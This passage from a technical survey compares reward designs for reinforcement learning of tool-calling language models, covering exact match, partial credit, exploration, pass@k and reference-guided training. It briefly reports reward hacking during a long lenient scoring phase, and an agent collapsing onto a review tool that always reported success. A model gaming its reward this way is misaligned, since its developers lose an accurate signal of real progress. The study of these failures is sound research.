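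The amount of data is a somewhat better explanation. Zhang, Dong and colleagues had about 70,000 examples, while Qian and colleagues had 4,000. Liu, Yin and colleagues used the same starting model as Tool-N1 with the smaller dataset, and the outcome reversed. The biggest gap was on synthetic single-turn calls, where ToolRL's reward scored 86.70% and exact match 77.50%. With many examples, a policy can learn nothing from the tasks on which it never earns the reward and still learn from the rest. With 4,000 tasks and four rollouts for each, it has fewer other tasks to learn from. However, exact match also won twice on BFCL with only 2,500 examples, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation either.

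The two original studies also gave credit for different things. Tool-N1's partial credit covers the tool name but not the arguments. Rollout B and a `get_weather` call for London that also omits the unit would both earn 0.4, so the model gets no extra reward for improving its arguments until they are all correct. ToolRL's reward gives B 1.75 and the London call 0.25.

An ablation by Liu, Yin and colleagues suggests that it matters which parts of a call earn partial credit. Accuracy on API-Bank was 64.15% when the reward gave credit only for the tool name, 69.51% when it also gave credit for argument names, and 72.19% when it added argument values. Training with an exact-match reward in the same set-up gave 64.82%. Credit for the tool name alone was therefore no better than exact match, and the improvement came from adding credit for arguments. The comparison with Tool-N1 is imperfect because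 the name-only version never rewarded correct arguments, whereas Tool-N1's partial credit still gave the full reward for a complete match.

Partial credit makes less difference when the output has few parts to get right. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares two rewards for a 3B model's final answers, one for exactly matching the reference answer and one for word overlap with it. The averages over five question sets were 48.0% with exact match and 48.2% with word overlap.

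No study has varied the amount of data and the credit for arguments separately, so the results can't show how much each contributes. They do rule out the claim that either reward is generally better for tool calling.

### Weighting format against correctness

In ToolRL's reward, the correctness term can change the total by 6 points and the format term by only 1. Qian and colleagues tested three alternatives. One shrinks the correctness range to −1 to 1, so that both terms have the same maximum. Another uses the smaller range for the first 30 steps, then switches to the full range and halves the format reward. The third changes both ranges gradually as $p$ rises from 0 to 1 over training. The format term runs from $-(2-p)$ to $2-p$, and the correctness term from $-(2+p)$ to $2+p$. The second column below gives the width of the correctness range divided by the width of the format range.

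| Version | Correctness range ÷ format range | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Equal maximum | 2 | 39.47 | 51.76 | 42.47 |
| Abrupt change | 2, then 12 | 38.85 | 50.66 | 41.33 |
| Gradual change | 1, rising to 3 | 45.71 | 53.81 | 46.85 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should carry more weight than format, and that changing the weights gradually works better than changing them abruptly. The second conclusion matches the scores, since the abrupt version was the worst on all three models and the gradual version was the best on two. The first conclusion is harder to accept, because the gradual version did about as well as the original reward or better, even though it gave correctness less relative weight throughout training.

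GRPO also limits the effect of such weights. If every rollout in a group passes the format check, multiplying the correctness term by 3 leaves the advantages unchanged, because normalisation within the group cancels the factor. The weights matter only in groups where some rollouts pass and others fail, which are common early in training. Later, such groups should mostly come from tasks where the model is unsure whether to call a tool or reply in text, since the format check depends on which fields the reference contains.

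The scores for the 1.5B model are consistent with this. With equal maximums, its accuracy on synthetic calls rose slightly from 77.96% to 78.56%, but its accuracy on requests without a suitable tool fell from 56.44% to 16.44%. A designer who changes the weight of the format term should therefore check whether the model still refrains from calling a tool when none is suitable.

### Rewarding longer reasoning

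Models trained in the style of DeepSeek-R1 often write longer reasoning as they improve, so Qian and colleagues added a reward term equal to the length of the reasoning divided by 512, capped at 1. The models wrote more, but BFCL scores fell from 46.20% to 33.23% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 52.98% to 48.89% for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama-3.2-3B gained less than a point. Raising the target gradually from 512 to 1,024 gave all three models lower scores than the fixed target did.

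Much of the loss for the 1.5B model again came from unnecessary calls. With the fixed length reward, it correctly made no call on only 4.52% of the requests that no tool fits. Zhang, Dong and colleagues did not reward length. Their 7B model's responses stayed about the same length during training, and their 14B model's became shorter. Both models became more accurate, so a single tool call doesn't seem to need ever longer reasoning.

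### Later refinements of partial credit

Partial-credit rewards have become common since ToolRL. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses the same parts and optimal pairing to train a much larger model, with hundreds of billions of parameters. Other designs change which parts earn credit and when.

Liu, Yin and colleagues object that adding up the parts can give a call credit for arguments passed to the wrong tool. Suppose another tool returns a city's long-term average temperature, and the model calls `climate_average(city="Paris", unit="C")`. Under ToolRL's formula as published, this call loses only the point for the tool name. It gets 3 of 4 points and a total reward of 2.5, more than rollout B's 1.75, although it answers a different question.

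Their reward makes each level depend on the one before:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong tool name} \\ 0.4 & \text{right tool name only} \\ 0.7 & \text{right tool name and argument names} \\ 1 & \text{everything right} \end{cases}$$

The program averages this score over the reference calls and adds a small term for format. Rollout A gets 1, B gets 0.4, and C, D and the climate call get 0. A model trained on ToolRL's data scored 59.62% on BFCL with this reward, compared with 57.73% with ToolRL's reward and 53.91% with exact match. Most of the gain over ToolRL's reward came from multi-turn tasks.

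The result suggests that finer credit is not always better. Each level is all or nothing, so B earns no more than the same call for London, and in that respect the reward is coarser than ToolRL's. The exact weights seem less important. Liu, Yin and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the credit, and accuracy on API-Bank ranged from 69.32%, with most of the weight on values, to 72.50%, with half on the tool name.

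The full MATCH method also selects which tasks to train on, favouring those near the limit of the policy's current ability. This raised BFCL accuracy to 62.87%. It also raised accuracy with the other two rewards by 2.3 to 3.5 points, but their order stayed the same. Partial credit can make such selection easier. *ToolSample* (2025) points out that when rewards are either 1 or 0, a group's mean determines its variance, so four rollouts with a mean of 0.5 must be two successes and two failures. With partial credit, the same mean could also come from four identical half-correct calls, which would give GRPO no learning signal. A program that uses both the mean and the variance can tell these groups apart.

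A search query can be correct without matching the reference word for word, but both ToolRL's reward and exact match give such a query no credit. Ni and colleagues score text arguments with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, but still require numbers to match exactly. Their 0.6B model scored 51.70% on BFCL and 53.00% on ACEBench, better than with either of the other rewards. The improvement was much larger on ACEBench, where the model trained with exact match scored 35.70%. Part of the improvement may come from their reward for text replies, which also uses ROUGE-L.

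Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. If the reference query is "weather in Paris tomorrow" and the model searches for "Paris weather tomorrow", the score is 0.57. If the reference is "flights to Paris" and the model searches for "flights from Paris", the score is 0.67, although the model's search would return the wrong flights.

Simple normalisation avoids some false negatives without this risk. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, ignore capitalisation and treat the text "20" as equal to the number 20. They use the same scoring program for training and testing. *Tool-R0* (2026) ignores differences in whitespace. Both rewards also penalise the model for making too many calls or adding too much to them.

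Designers differ on which part of a tool call should earn the most credit. Laskar and colleagues assign 0.2 to format, 0.3 to the tool name and 0.5 to the arguments. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives arguments a weight of 0.5, because they were slightly harder for its models to learn than tool names. Favouring arguments is the opposite of what worked best in the MATCH experiments, although there the arguments earned nothing unless the tool was right.

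Cheng and colleagues score the call by exact match and give graded credit for the reasoning. One term measures whether a second model succeeds more often when it continues from the policy's reasoning. Another checks whether the reasoning identifies what each argument requires and how to get from the user's words to a valid value, such as "CA" for a city in California. This second term applies only to calls that match the reference. With these additions, Llama-3.2-3B reached 72.21% on BFCL's single-turn requests, against 64.26% with exact match alone. Replacing the exact-match part with ToolRL's reward while keeping the additions lowered the score to 66.73%. Partial credit for the call seems to be less useful when the policy gets a graded signal from another source.

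### How to choose for a given model and dataset

The best guide to choosing between the two is how often the starting model already matches the references. A designer can sample eight or 16 rollouts for each of a few hundred tasks, normalise the values, and count the tasks on which some rollouts match and others don't. If that is a large share, exact match will provide plenty of signal and reward unfinished work less than partial credit would. If most tasks have no matching rollout, the model will learn little from an exact-match reward, and partial credit is the safer starting point. This rule follows from how GRPO works, but none of the studies above directly tested it as a way to choose a reward. MATCH does use exact-match rates from 128 rollouts per task to estimate each task's initial difficulty.

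Reading some of the failures can also show whether partial credit would help. If no rollout matches because the reference is wrong or the user's request has several good answers, partial credit will only pull the model towards one arbitrary call. If the rollouts have the right tool and most of the right arguments, partial credit rewards real progress. The credit should then extend to the arguments, because points for format and tool name alone did not beat exact match in either study that tried them. Making the argument credit depend on the right tool name is a small change that has worked well so far, though only the group that proposed it has reported results.

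The choice between partial credit and exact match also depends on how much harm a near miss can do. A search that returns 20 results instead of 10 is nearly as good as the reference, so partial credit is fair. A refund to the wrong customer may match three arguments out of four and still be worse than no call. For tools that move money or delete records, requiring an exact match on the important arguments makes more sense, even if it slows training.

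A short round of SFT before reinforcement learning can raise the match rate and make exact match workable. Removing this step from Cheng and colleagues' method lowered BFCL scores by 6.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Qian and colleagues, however, found that their reward worked better on models without prior SFT.

Whatever the scoring formula, the designer should decide explicitly how much reward a correct refusal earns. Cheng and colleagues give full credit for a fixed refusal message, Liu, Yin and colleagues leave refusal examples out of the policy update, and Tool-N1's format rule requires a tool call in every rewarded output. Refusals account for much of the difference between rewards in ToolRL's ablation, so results should report them separately.

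Training a small model takes little enough compute that it's practical to try both rewards. Each of Qian and colleagues' GRPO runs used 4,000 examples and two A100 GPUs. The comparison should use held-out tasks and a common measure, since training rewards on different scales can't be compared. It should also include a second benchmark, because the better reward differed between benchmarks for four of the six models in the table above. Several runs per reward would show whether a gap of one or two points is larger than the variation between runs.

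A designer can also change the reward during training, as *Tool Zero* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does by adjusting how strict its partial credit is. Starting with partial credit and moving towards exact match would give a weak model some early guidance and later remove the points for incomplete calls. ToolRL's experiments with scale suggest making that change gradually.

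## How matching a reference affects exploration

Neither exact match nor partial credit rewards a correct answer reached with a different tool from the one in the reference, so GRPO makes that method less likely. Over many updates, the policy can stop sampling it altogether.

### The Paris rollouts as one group

Suppose the four Paris rollouts form one GRPO group. ToolRL's reward gives them 4, 1.75, −2 and −2. The mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 2.56, so rollout A's advantage is (4 − 0.44) / 2.56 = +1.39. The table compares this reward with exact match and with an outcome check, which tests whether the user got the right temperature in Celsius.

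| Rollout | ToolRL's reward | Exact match | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reference call | +1.39 | +1.73 | +1 |
| B: `unit` missing, answer in °F | +0.51 | −0.58 | −1 |
| C: correct answer from another tool | −0.95 | −0.58 | +1 |
| D: irrelevant news search | −0.95 | −0.58 | −1 |

With ToolRL's reward, the update encourages B, which has the wrong unit, and discourages the correct C as strongly as the useless D. An exact-match reward doesn't encourage B, but it still scores C as a failure.

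The penalty on C, the alternative tool, grows as the policy gets better at matching. In a group of eight with five copies of A and one each of B, C and D, ToolRL's reward gives C an advantage of −1.66, because the group's average reward is now higher. B's advantage drops to −0.18, so the reward encourages incomplete calls less as the policy improves.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly matching a reference can remove a method. When rewards are 1 or 0, the gap between the advantages of a success and a failure is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of successes in the group. This gap is at least 2. If the policy starts out choosing `get_weather` and `forecast` equally often, and each update multiplies the odds in favour of `get_weather` by $e^{0.1 \times 2} \approx 1.22$, the odds after 25 updates are about 148 to 1. At that point, 95% of groups of eight contain no `forecast`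 call. If every rollout in such a group matches the reference, all the advantages are zero and the group does nothing to make `forecast` more likely again.

Real updates are noisier than this. Clipping slows them, and other tasks in the dataset may have `forecast` as their reference. Qian and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to let the policy adapt more freely, but that penalty could have helped preserve old behaviour.

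Losing `forecast` matters only when `get_weather` is down or missing. After a failure, a narrow policy can keep repeating the same call. In one setting in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), about 70% of the dialogues from plain GRPO training contained an exactly repeated tool call. Nothing in the context recorded that a call had failed, so a policy with little randomness made it again.

### Longer tasks have more valid paths

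If each step of a task has two workable tools, a six-step task has $2^6 = 64$ correct sequences, even before counting different orders. A single reference trajectory covers one of them. If a policy always solves the task and picks the reference's tool 80% of the time at each step, exact match would reject 20% of its correct rollouts on a one-step task and 74% on a six-step task.

Partial credit reduces this loss, because a rollout that differs at one step keeps most of its points. It still scores below a full match, so its advantage turns negative once most of the group follows the reference. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TIER* that this problem worsens as the number of valid paths grows. A model they trained with ToolRL's reward solved none of their five- and six-call tasks, although one trained with a simple outcome reward also failed on those tasks.

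How developers prepare the data can restrict exploration further. Qian and colleagues train on single steps taken from recorded dialogues, as Zhang, Dong and colleagues do, so the policy always continues from the reference's previous calls. If it chooses a different tool at step one, training never tests whether that choice would have led to a good step two.

### When a reference helps a weak model

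The argument so far depends on the policy already finding correct solutions. A weak model may find almost none, in which case a reference can help it find a wider range of solutions.

Suppose a model calls `get_weather` in 5% of rollouts and fills in both arguments correctly in 5% of those calls, so that 0.25% of its rollouts are fully correct. If it has no other working method, about 2% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success, and exact match and an outcome check give no signal in the other groups. But 34% of groups contain at least one `get_weather` call. In a group of one B and three Ds, ToolRL's reward gives B an advantage of +1.73, so the model learns to pick the tool and then has a realistic chance of finding the missing argument.

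Abdelaziz and colleagues had this problem in pilot runs. Their model learned to write valid calls well before it reliably chose the right tools, so it earned the reward for covering the reference steps too rarely to learn from it. They added a bonus for matching tool names.

Outcome rewards can also push a weak model away from tools. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that GRPO gave tool-call tokens a negative advantage in groups with mixed results, and no signal in groups where every rollout failed. A model that still uses a tool poorly may do better without it at first, and the update then discourages tool calls before the model has had enough practice with them.

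In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) observed small models use tools less and less when the reward covered only the final answer. They trained the models on mathematics problems, using trajectories from a 235-billion-parameter model as references. One reward added ToolRL-style matching to the answer check. Another added a point for using the same set of tools as the reference, in any order, and a point if every call ran without error.

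The reward based on the set of tools did best in the ablation. It scored 21.08% on questions that required document search, a task outside the training data, compared with 18.22% for the answer alone and 15.61% for strict matching. Some of its lead over strict matching came from the term for valid calls. Adding that term to strict matching raised its score to 18.19%, which was still about 2.9 points lower.

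The results are less clear on whether strict matching is worse than using no reference. In the study's main results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, strict matching scored slightly higher than the answer-only reward on the same questions (19.10% and 18.89%), but in the ablation it scored lower. Choi and colleagues' results support using the reference loosely for small models, but they don't establish how much harm strict matching does.

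### Accepting, sampling and reinforcing an alternative

Training preserves a method such as `forecast` only if the reward accepts it, the policy samples it, and the update reinforces it. Each of these steps can fail separately, and each failure needs a different fix.

An outcome check accepts rollout C. But if the policy calls `forecast` in only 1% of rollouts, 92% of groups of eight rollouts won't include a call to it, and the improved reward can't reinforce its use in those groups. More rollouts per task would help, and so would hints or demonstrations that lead the policy to the method.

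Even when C appears, the update doesn't favour it over A, because GRPO's objective doesn't depend on how the policy divides its attempts among correct methods. If most successes use `get_weather`, the policy can eventually stop using `forecast` by chance alone. Accepting alternative methods stops training from systematically discouraging them, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep using them.

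*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) gave agents that reason about images a bonus for successful tool use. The share of rollouts with a tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only marginally, and the extra calls did not necessarily make exploration more varied.

### Tool Zero's move from lenient to strict scoring

The lenient score in *Tool Zero* splits the model's call and the reference call into sets of words and values, $Y$ and $Y^*$, and measures how much of the reference the model reproduced:

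$$r_{\text{general}} = -0.5 + \frac{|Y \cap Y^*|}{|Y^*|}$$

The strict score is an exact-match reward with a bonus of 0.3 for correctly combining several tools and a penalty of 0.3 for each wrong argument value. The weight on the strict score rises smoothly with the training step $t$:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \sigma\, r_{\text{strict}} + (1-\sigma)\, r_{\text{general}}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(t-m)}}$$

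The main runs used a midpoint of $m = 25$ and a steepness of $\kappa = 0.1$, which give the strict score a weight of 8% at the start, 50% at step 25 and 92% at step 50. A separate format reward adds 0 or 1.

The schedule's early phase is called exploratory, but the lenient score gives credit for incomplete copies of the reference, not for other ways of doing the task. The Paris group shows this. The reference has five elements: the tool name, two argument names and two values. On the lenient measure, rollout A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1. C, the correct answer, shares nothing with the reference and scores −0.5. D, an irrelevant search, shares the word "Paris" and scores −0.3. Under the lenient score alone, C's advantage is −1.17 and D's is −0.65, so the update discourages the correct answer more than the irrelevant search.

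The schedule seems to help accuracy. In the ablation on BFCL version 3, plain GRPO scored 59.96% and GRPO with the schedule scored 62.54%. The full method, which also hides tool names so that the model has to read their descriptions, scored 65.22%. That figure comes from a base model, whereas the ablation describes an instruction-tuned one, so not all of the remaining gain comes from the reward. Tool Zero's 7B model also beat ToolRL's by 6.84 points, but it drew on a pool of roughly 99,000 examples, compared with ToolRL's 4,000.

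Of the midpoints tested for the transition out of the lenient phase (0, 25, 50 and 100), 25 worked best. Midpoints of 50 or later lowered accuracy, which *Tool Zero* attributes to reward hacking during a long lenient phase. A gentler transition consistently worked better than a steep one.

### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled attempts are correct, the usual estimate is

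$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. A gain at $k=1$ may therefore mean only that the model more often solves problems it could already solve, while a gain at large $k$ suggests that it can solve more problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at $k=128$. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

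Several later results agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Yang took each trained model's score on problems its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the starting model's score on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as such after Yang resampled or read the solutions.

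There are also clear counterexamples. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of programming puzzles on which a 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 0% even with 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all the test puzzles in that family. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may explain why results differ. In its controlled experiments, pass@128 improved only when pre-training had not already covered the task well and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Unfamiliar puzzles can meet both conditions, but standard mathematics benchmarks fail the first because pre-training already covers them well.

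The mathematics experiments rewarded any solution that reached the right answer. If policies narrow even under that reward, a call-matching reward adds a second cause of narrowing in tool calling. But unfamiliar company software may be more like the puzzles than like school mathematics, so the model could have more to discover.

### What the tests with tools found

Access to a tool can let a model solve problems it could otherwise only guess at, even without training. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove this with a function whose output is effectively random. A model without tools has a $2^{-m}$ chance of guessing an $m$-bit output correctly, but a model that can call the function gets it in one step. Their experiments compare a trained model that uses a code interpreter with a model that writes only text, so they show the benefit of the interpreter, not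 of reinforcement learning.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) separates the effect of training from that of a code interpreter by comparing trained and untrained versions of a 7B mathematics model, with and without the interpreter. The interpreter raised pass@k on problems from two years of the AIME contest, but the untrained models again matched or overtook the trained ones as $k$ increased.

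In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for search. They trained one copy of a 7B model with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only the exact final answer, and another with SFT on expert trajectories for the same questions. They gave both models 64 attempts at each of 100 "bridge" questions, where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director.

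| Model | Bridge questions solved within 64 attempts | Distinct query sequences per question |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 | 40.1 |
| SFT on expert trajectories | 73 | 14.7 |
| GRPO on final answers | 81 | 45.5 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from weak evidence that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. The GRPO model gained five questions and lost one. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Comparison questions, which need two independent searches, also split five to one. Pooling the two sets reduces the figure to about 4%, but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

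The GRPO model was also slightly worse than the starting model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). Its searches were more varied, which alone can lower pass@1 while raising pass@64, so the result could reflect more varied attempts as much as a new skill. Adding a bonus for retrieving sets of documents not yet seen in the training batch did not help, as that version gained four bridge questions and lost three.

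The contrast with SFT is stronger. The GRPO model solved nine bridge questions that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved only one that the GRPO model missed. Copying reference trajectories token by token also cut the number of distinct query sequences by almost two-thirds. This is the closest evidence here on how references affect exploration, but SFT is a tighter constraint than a call-matching reward because it trains on the wording as well as the calls. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train the same model on the same tools with a call-matching reward and an outcome reward, then compare pass@k.

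### What to log during training

Reward can rise when a policy solves more tasks, but also when it is abandoning working methods, so the reward curve alone isn't enough to tell which is happening. A practical routine is to set aside about 100 tasks with a reliable outcome check and, at each checkpoint, sample perhaps 64 rollouts per task at a fixed temperature. These rollouts provide most of the useful measurements.

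Entropy is the cheapest to track. At each token it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is near zero when the policy is almost certain what comes next. Most tokens in a JSON call are brackets and fixed names, so it makes sense to log entropy separately at the tool name and the argument values. Entropy doesn't always fall. In *Agent-World* (2026), it rose steadily while 8B and 14B models trained across many environments with executable rewards.

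Higher entropy may only mean more varied wording, though. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so low entropy explained only part of the narrowing.

The number of distinct successful call sequences is closer to what a designer cares about. If 50 of 64 Paris rollouts succeed with `get_weather` and three with `forecast`, the policy has two working methods. The count should merge sequences that differ only trivially, such as "Paris" and "paris", and exclude failures, since a policy can fail in many different ways. The count also depends on the number of samples, so that number has to stay the same between checkpoints.

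Variation in the reward is a poor measure of exploration. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent being trained to make slides was collapsing onto a single review tool that always reported success, but its developers at first took the high reward variance at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety. Counting the calls to each tool would have shown the collapse.

Pass@1 and pass@64 are most informative together. If pass@1 rises while pass@64 falls, the policy is becoming more reliable on some tasks and losing the ability to solve others. Both should be scored by checking outcomes, because the call-matching reward would count every alternative solution as a failure. The length limit should also stay fixed. Yang found that, at tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished in time, so the share of unfinished rollouts should be logged too.

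Finally, a designer can sample low-scoring training rollouts and have a person or an outcome check judge them. If 30 of 200 are correct, about 15% of the low scores are wrong, give or take five points. The best time to measure this share is before training starts. If it falls later, the reward may have improved, or the policy may have stopped producing the correct alternatives. The second explanation is more likely if the number of distinct successful sequences has also fallen.

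## Using the reference to guide attempts instead of scoring them

A designer can also use a stored solution to help the policy succeed, and score the rollout with a separate check. For the Paris request, the prompt for some attempts could include the call `get_weather(city="Paris", unit="C")`, while any rollout that reports 18 °C earns the full reward. That includes rollout C, which gets the right answer from `forecast`.

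Guidance matters most for weak models, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, compared five kinds of guidance on two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. They trained on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL version 3, tested on the rest, and used ACEBench to measure transfer. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially solved 3.5% of the test tasks, a rate at which about three-quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

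The reward in these experiments still depended on the reference, because a rollout earned 1 only if it passed both a check of the final state and a check of its calls against the reference path. The experiments therefore test whether guidance makes success easier to reach, but not whether it preserves methods that differ from the reference.

### Five kinds of guidance

The most familiar option is to run SFT on reference trajectories before reinforcement learning. Hao and colleagues split each trajectory into single steps for SFT, then used GRPO on whole conversations.

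Training can also include the reference trajectory in the GRPO group, as an eighth alongside seven rollouts from the policy. The reference then has less influence on the policy as the policy improves. If all seven rollouts fail, the reference gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If five of the seven succeed, the reference gets +0.58, the same as the policy's own successes. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero.

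This design comes from LUFFY, a method for mathematics by Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. In their tests, a simple mixture made the policy lose variety faster than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The policy mostly reinforced the parts of the reference that it already considered likely. LUFFY therefore replaces the probability $\pi$ of each reference token in the objective with

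$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + 0.1}, \qquad f'(\pi) = \frac{0.1}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

The slope $f'$, which multiplies the token's gradient, is about 8.3 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9, so training concentrates on steps the policy would rarely take by itself. Hao and colleagues left out this reweighting to keep the comparison between kinds of guidance simple, so their results don't test LUFFY as a whole.

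Hints are a less direct form of guidance. In the hint experiment, the policy made six ordinary attempts at each task and two with a written hint about how to approach it. The program then deleted the hint and updated the policy as if it had made those two attempts from the task description alone.

The other two methods alternate GRPO with SFT. When every rollout for a task fails, the program adds that task and its reference trajectory to a set for the next round of SFT. The idea comes from ReLIFT, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*. On mathematics questions, they found that SFT helped most where the model had failed all eight attempts. On easier questions, reinforcement learning did better, and SFT made the model fail some it had previously solved. Training quickly collapsed when they ran an SFT step after every reinforcement learning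 step.

The fifth method adds written reflections. GPT-5-mini reads a failed rollout alongside the reference, diagnoses the error and writes three to five similar scenarios with correct calls. In one case, the policy guessed a username and password to post a tweet, and the reflection advised asking the user for them. The policy trains on these reflections and the reference trajectories for failed tasks.

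### How tool calls lost their structure

Without guidance, GRPO made both models worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 3.5% to 0% on the BFCL test tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B from 12.5% to 1.5%.

Hao and colleagues traced this to control tokens, which mark where a tool call or a turn begins and ends. Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then fragments of the call format began to appear in its replies, such as an opening tag with no call after it. Eventually, most outputs contained little more than that opening tag and the marker that ends a turn, because training had made these tokens so likely that they displaced the call. Replies with stray fragments appear before the calls disappear, so counting them gives a designer an early warning.

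The collapsed model could still choose tools and fill in arguments when the prompt didn't trigger the damaged format, though training had not improved that ability. It scored 0% on ACEBench tasks presented in Qwen's usual call format. With ACEBench's own template, which uses a different syntax, it scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26%.

Such a collapse isn't inevitable. Qian and colleagues trained a model of the same size and family with GRPO on 4,000 single steps, and it improved. Hao and colleagues' models had to complete whole conversations and started from very low success rates. They also went through the training tasks about 60 times (300 updates with a batch size of 60). Hao and colleagues did not vary the amount of data, so we can't tell how much this repetition contributed to the collapse.

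### What each kind of guidance achieved

The table gives average accuracy in per cent after the last training step. The ACEBench columns are for Qwen2.5-1.5B only.

| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL, Qwen3-1.7B | ACEBench, usual call format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| SFT only | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| GRPO only | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 24.75 |
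| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| GRPO with a reference rollout | 1.5 | 0 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| GRPO with hints | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 22.5 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Alternating GRPO with SFT on failed tasks was the only approach that avoided collapse and beat plain SFT on both models. Adding reflections helped one model and hurt the other. Some of the gain may have come from the extra examples that GPT-5-mini wrote, which no other method received.

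However, training weakened transfer, and every trained version scored below the untrained model on ACEBench. With reflections, accuracy fell by about 6 points when only the tools and tasks were new and by 14 points when the call format was new as well, so much of the loss came from the model becoming tied to the syntax in its training data. This was worse with a separate SFT stage, after which the model scored 0% with the new format.

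Several details limit what the comparison can prove. The Qwen3 model that had SFT before GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, probably because of an avoidable mistake in data preparation. The GRPO prompts contained an empty reasoning section that the SFT data lacked. The SFT configuration also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's. Hao and colleagues suggest that a shared learning rate may have contributed to the instability of the methods that mix guidance into GRPO. They scored only the final version of each model, so the scores can't distinguish a run that did well before collapsing from one that never improved.

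### A dispute over the mathematics results

LUFFY and ReLIFT both appeared to beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for the usual sequence. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, Ma and colleagues reported 52.6% for ReLIFT with 8,640 worked solutions. The usual sequence reached 50.8% with the same number of solutions and 50.7% with about 46,000.

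However, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced these advantages to faulty baselines. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed only part of each batch's gradient to the optimiser during SFT. A second bug weighted examples incorrectly. With both fixed, SFT alone averaged 52.2% and SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0%, compared with 46.3% for their rerun of LUFFY and 48.8% for ReLIFT.

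In the tool-use results, by contrast, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher with alternating training (20.0%) than with SFT followed by GRPO (17.25%). The difference could be due to how well each model performed before reinforcement learning began. After SFT on about 46,000 worked solutions, the mathematics model already earned more than 80% of the available reward. Hao and colleagues' model solved only about 17% of its test tasks after SFT, so it probably still needed regular help. Limozin and colleagues studied only mathematics and leave open whether mixing in references would help on top of properly implemented SFT.

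### Showing the reference only during training

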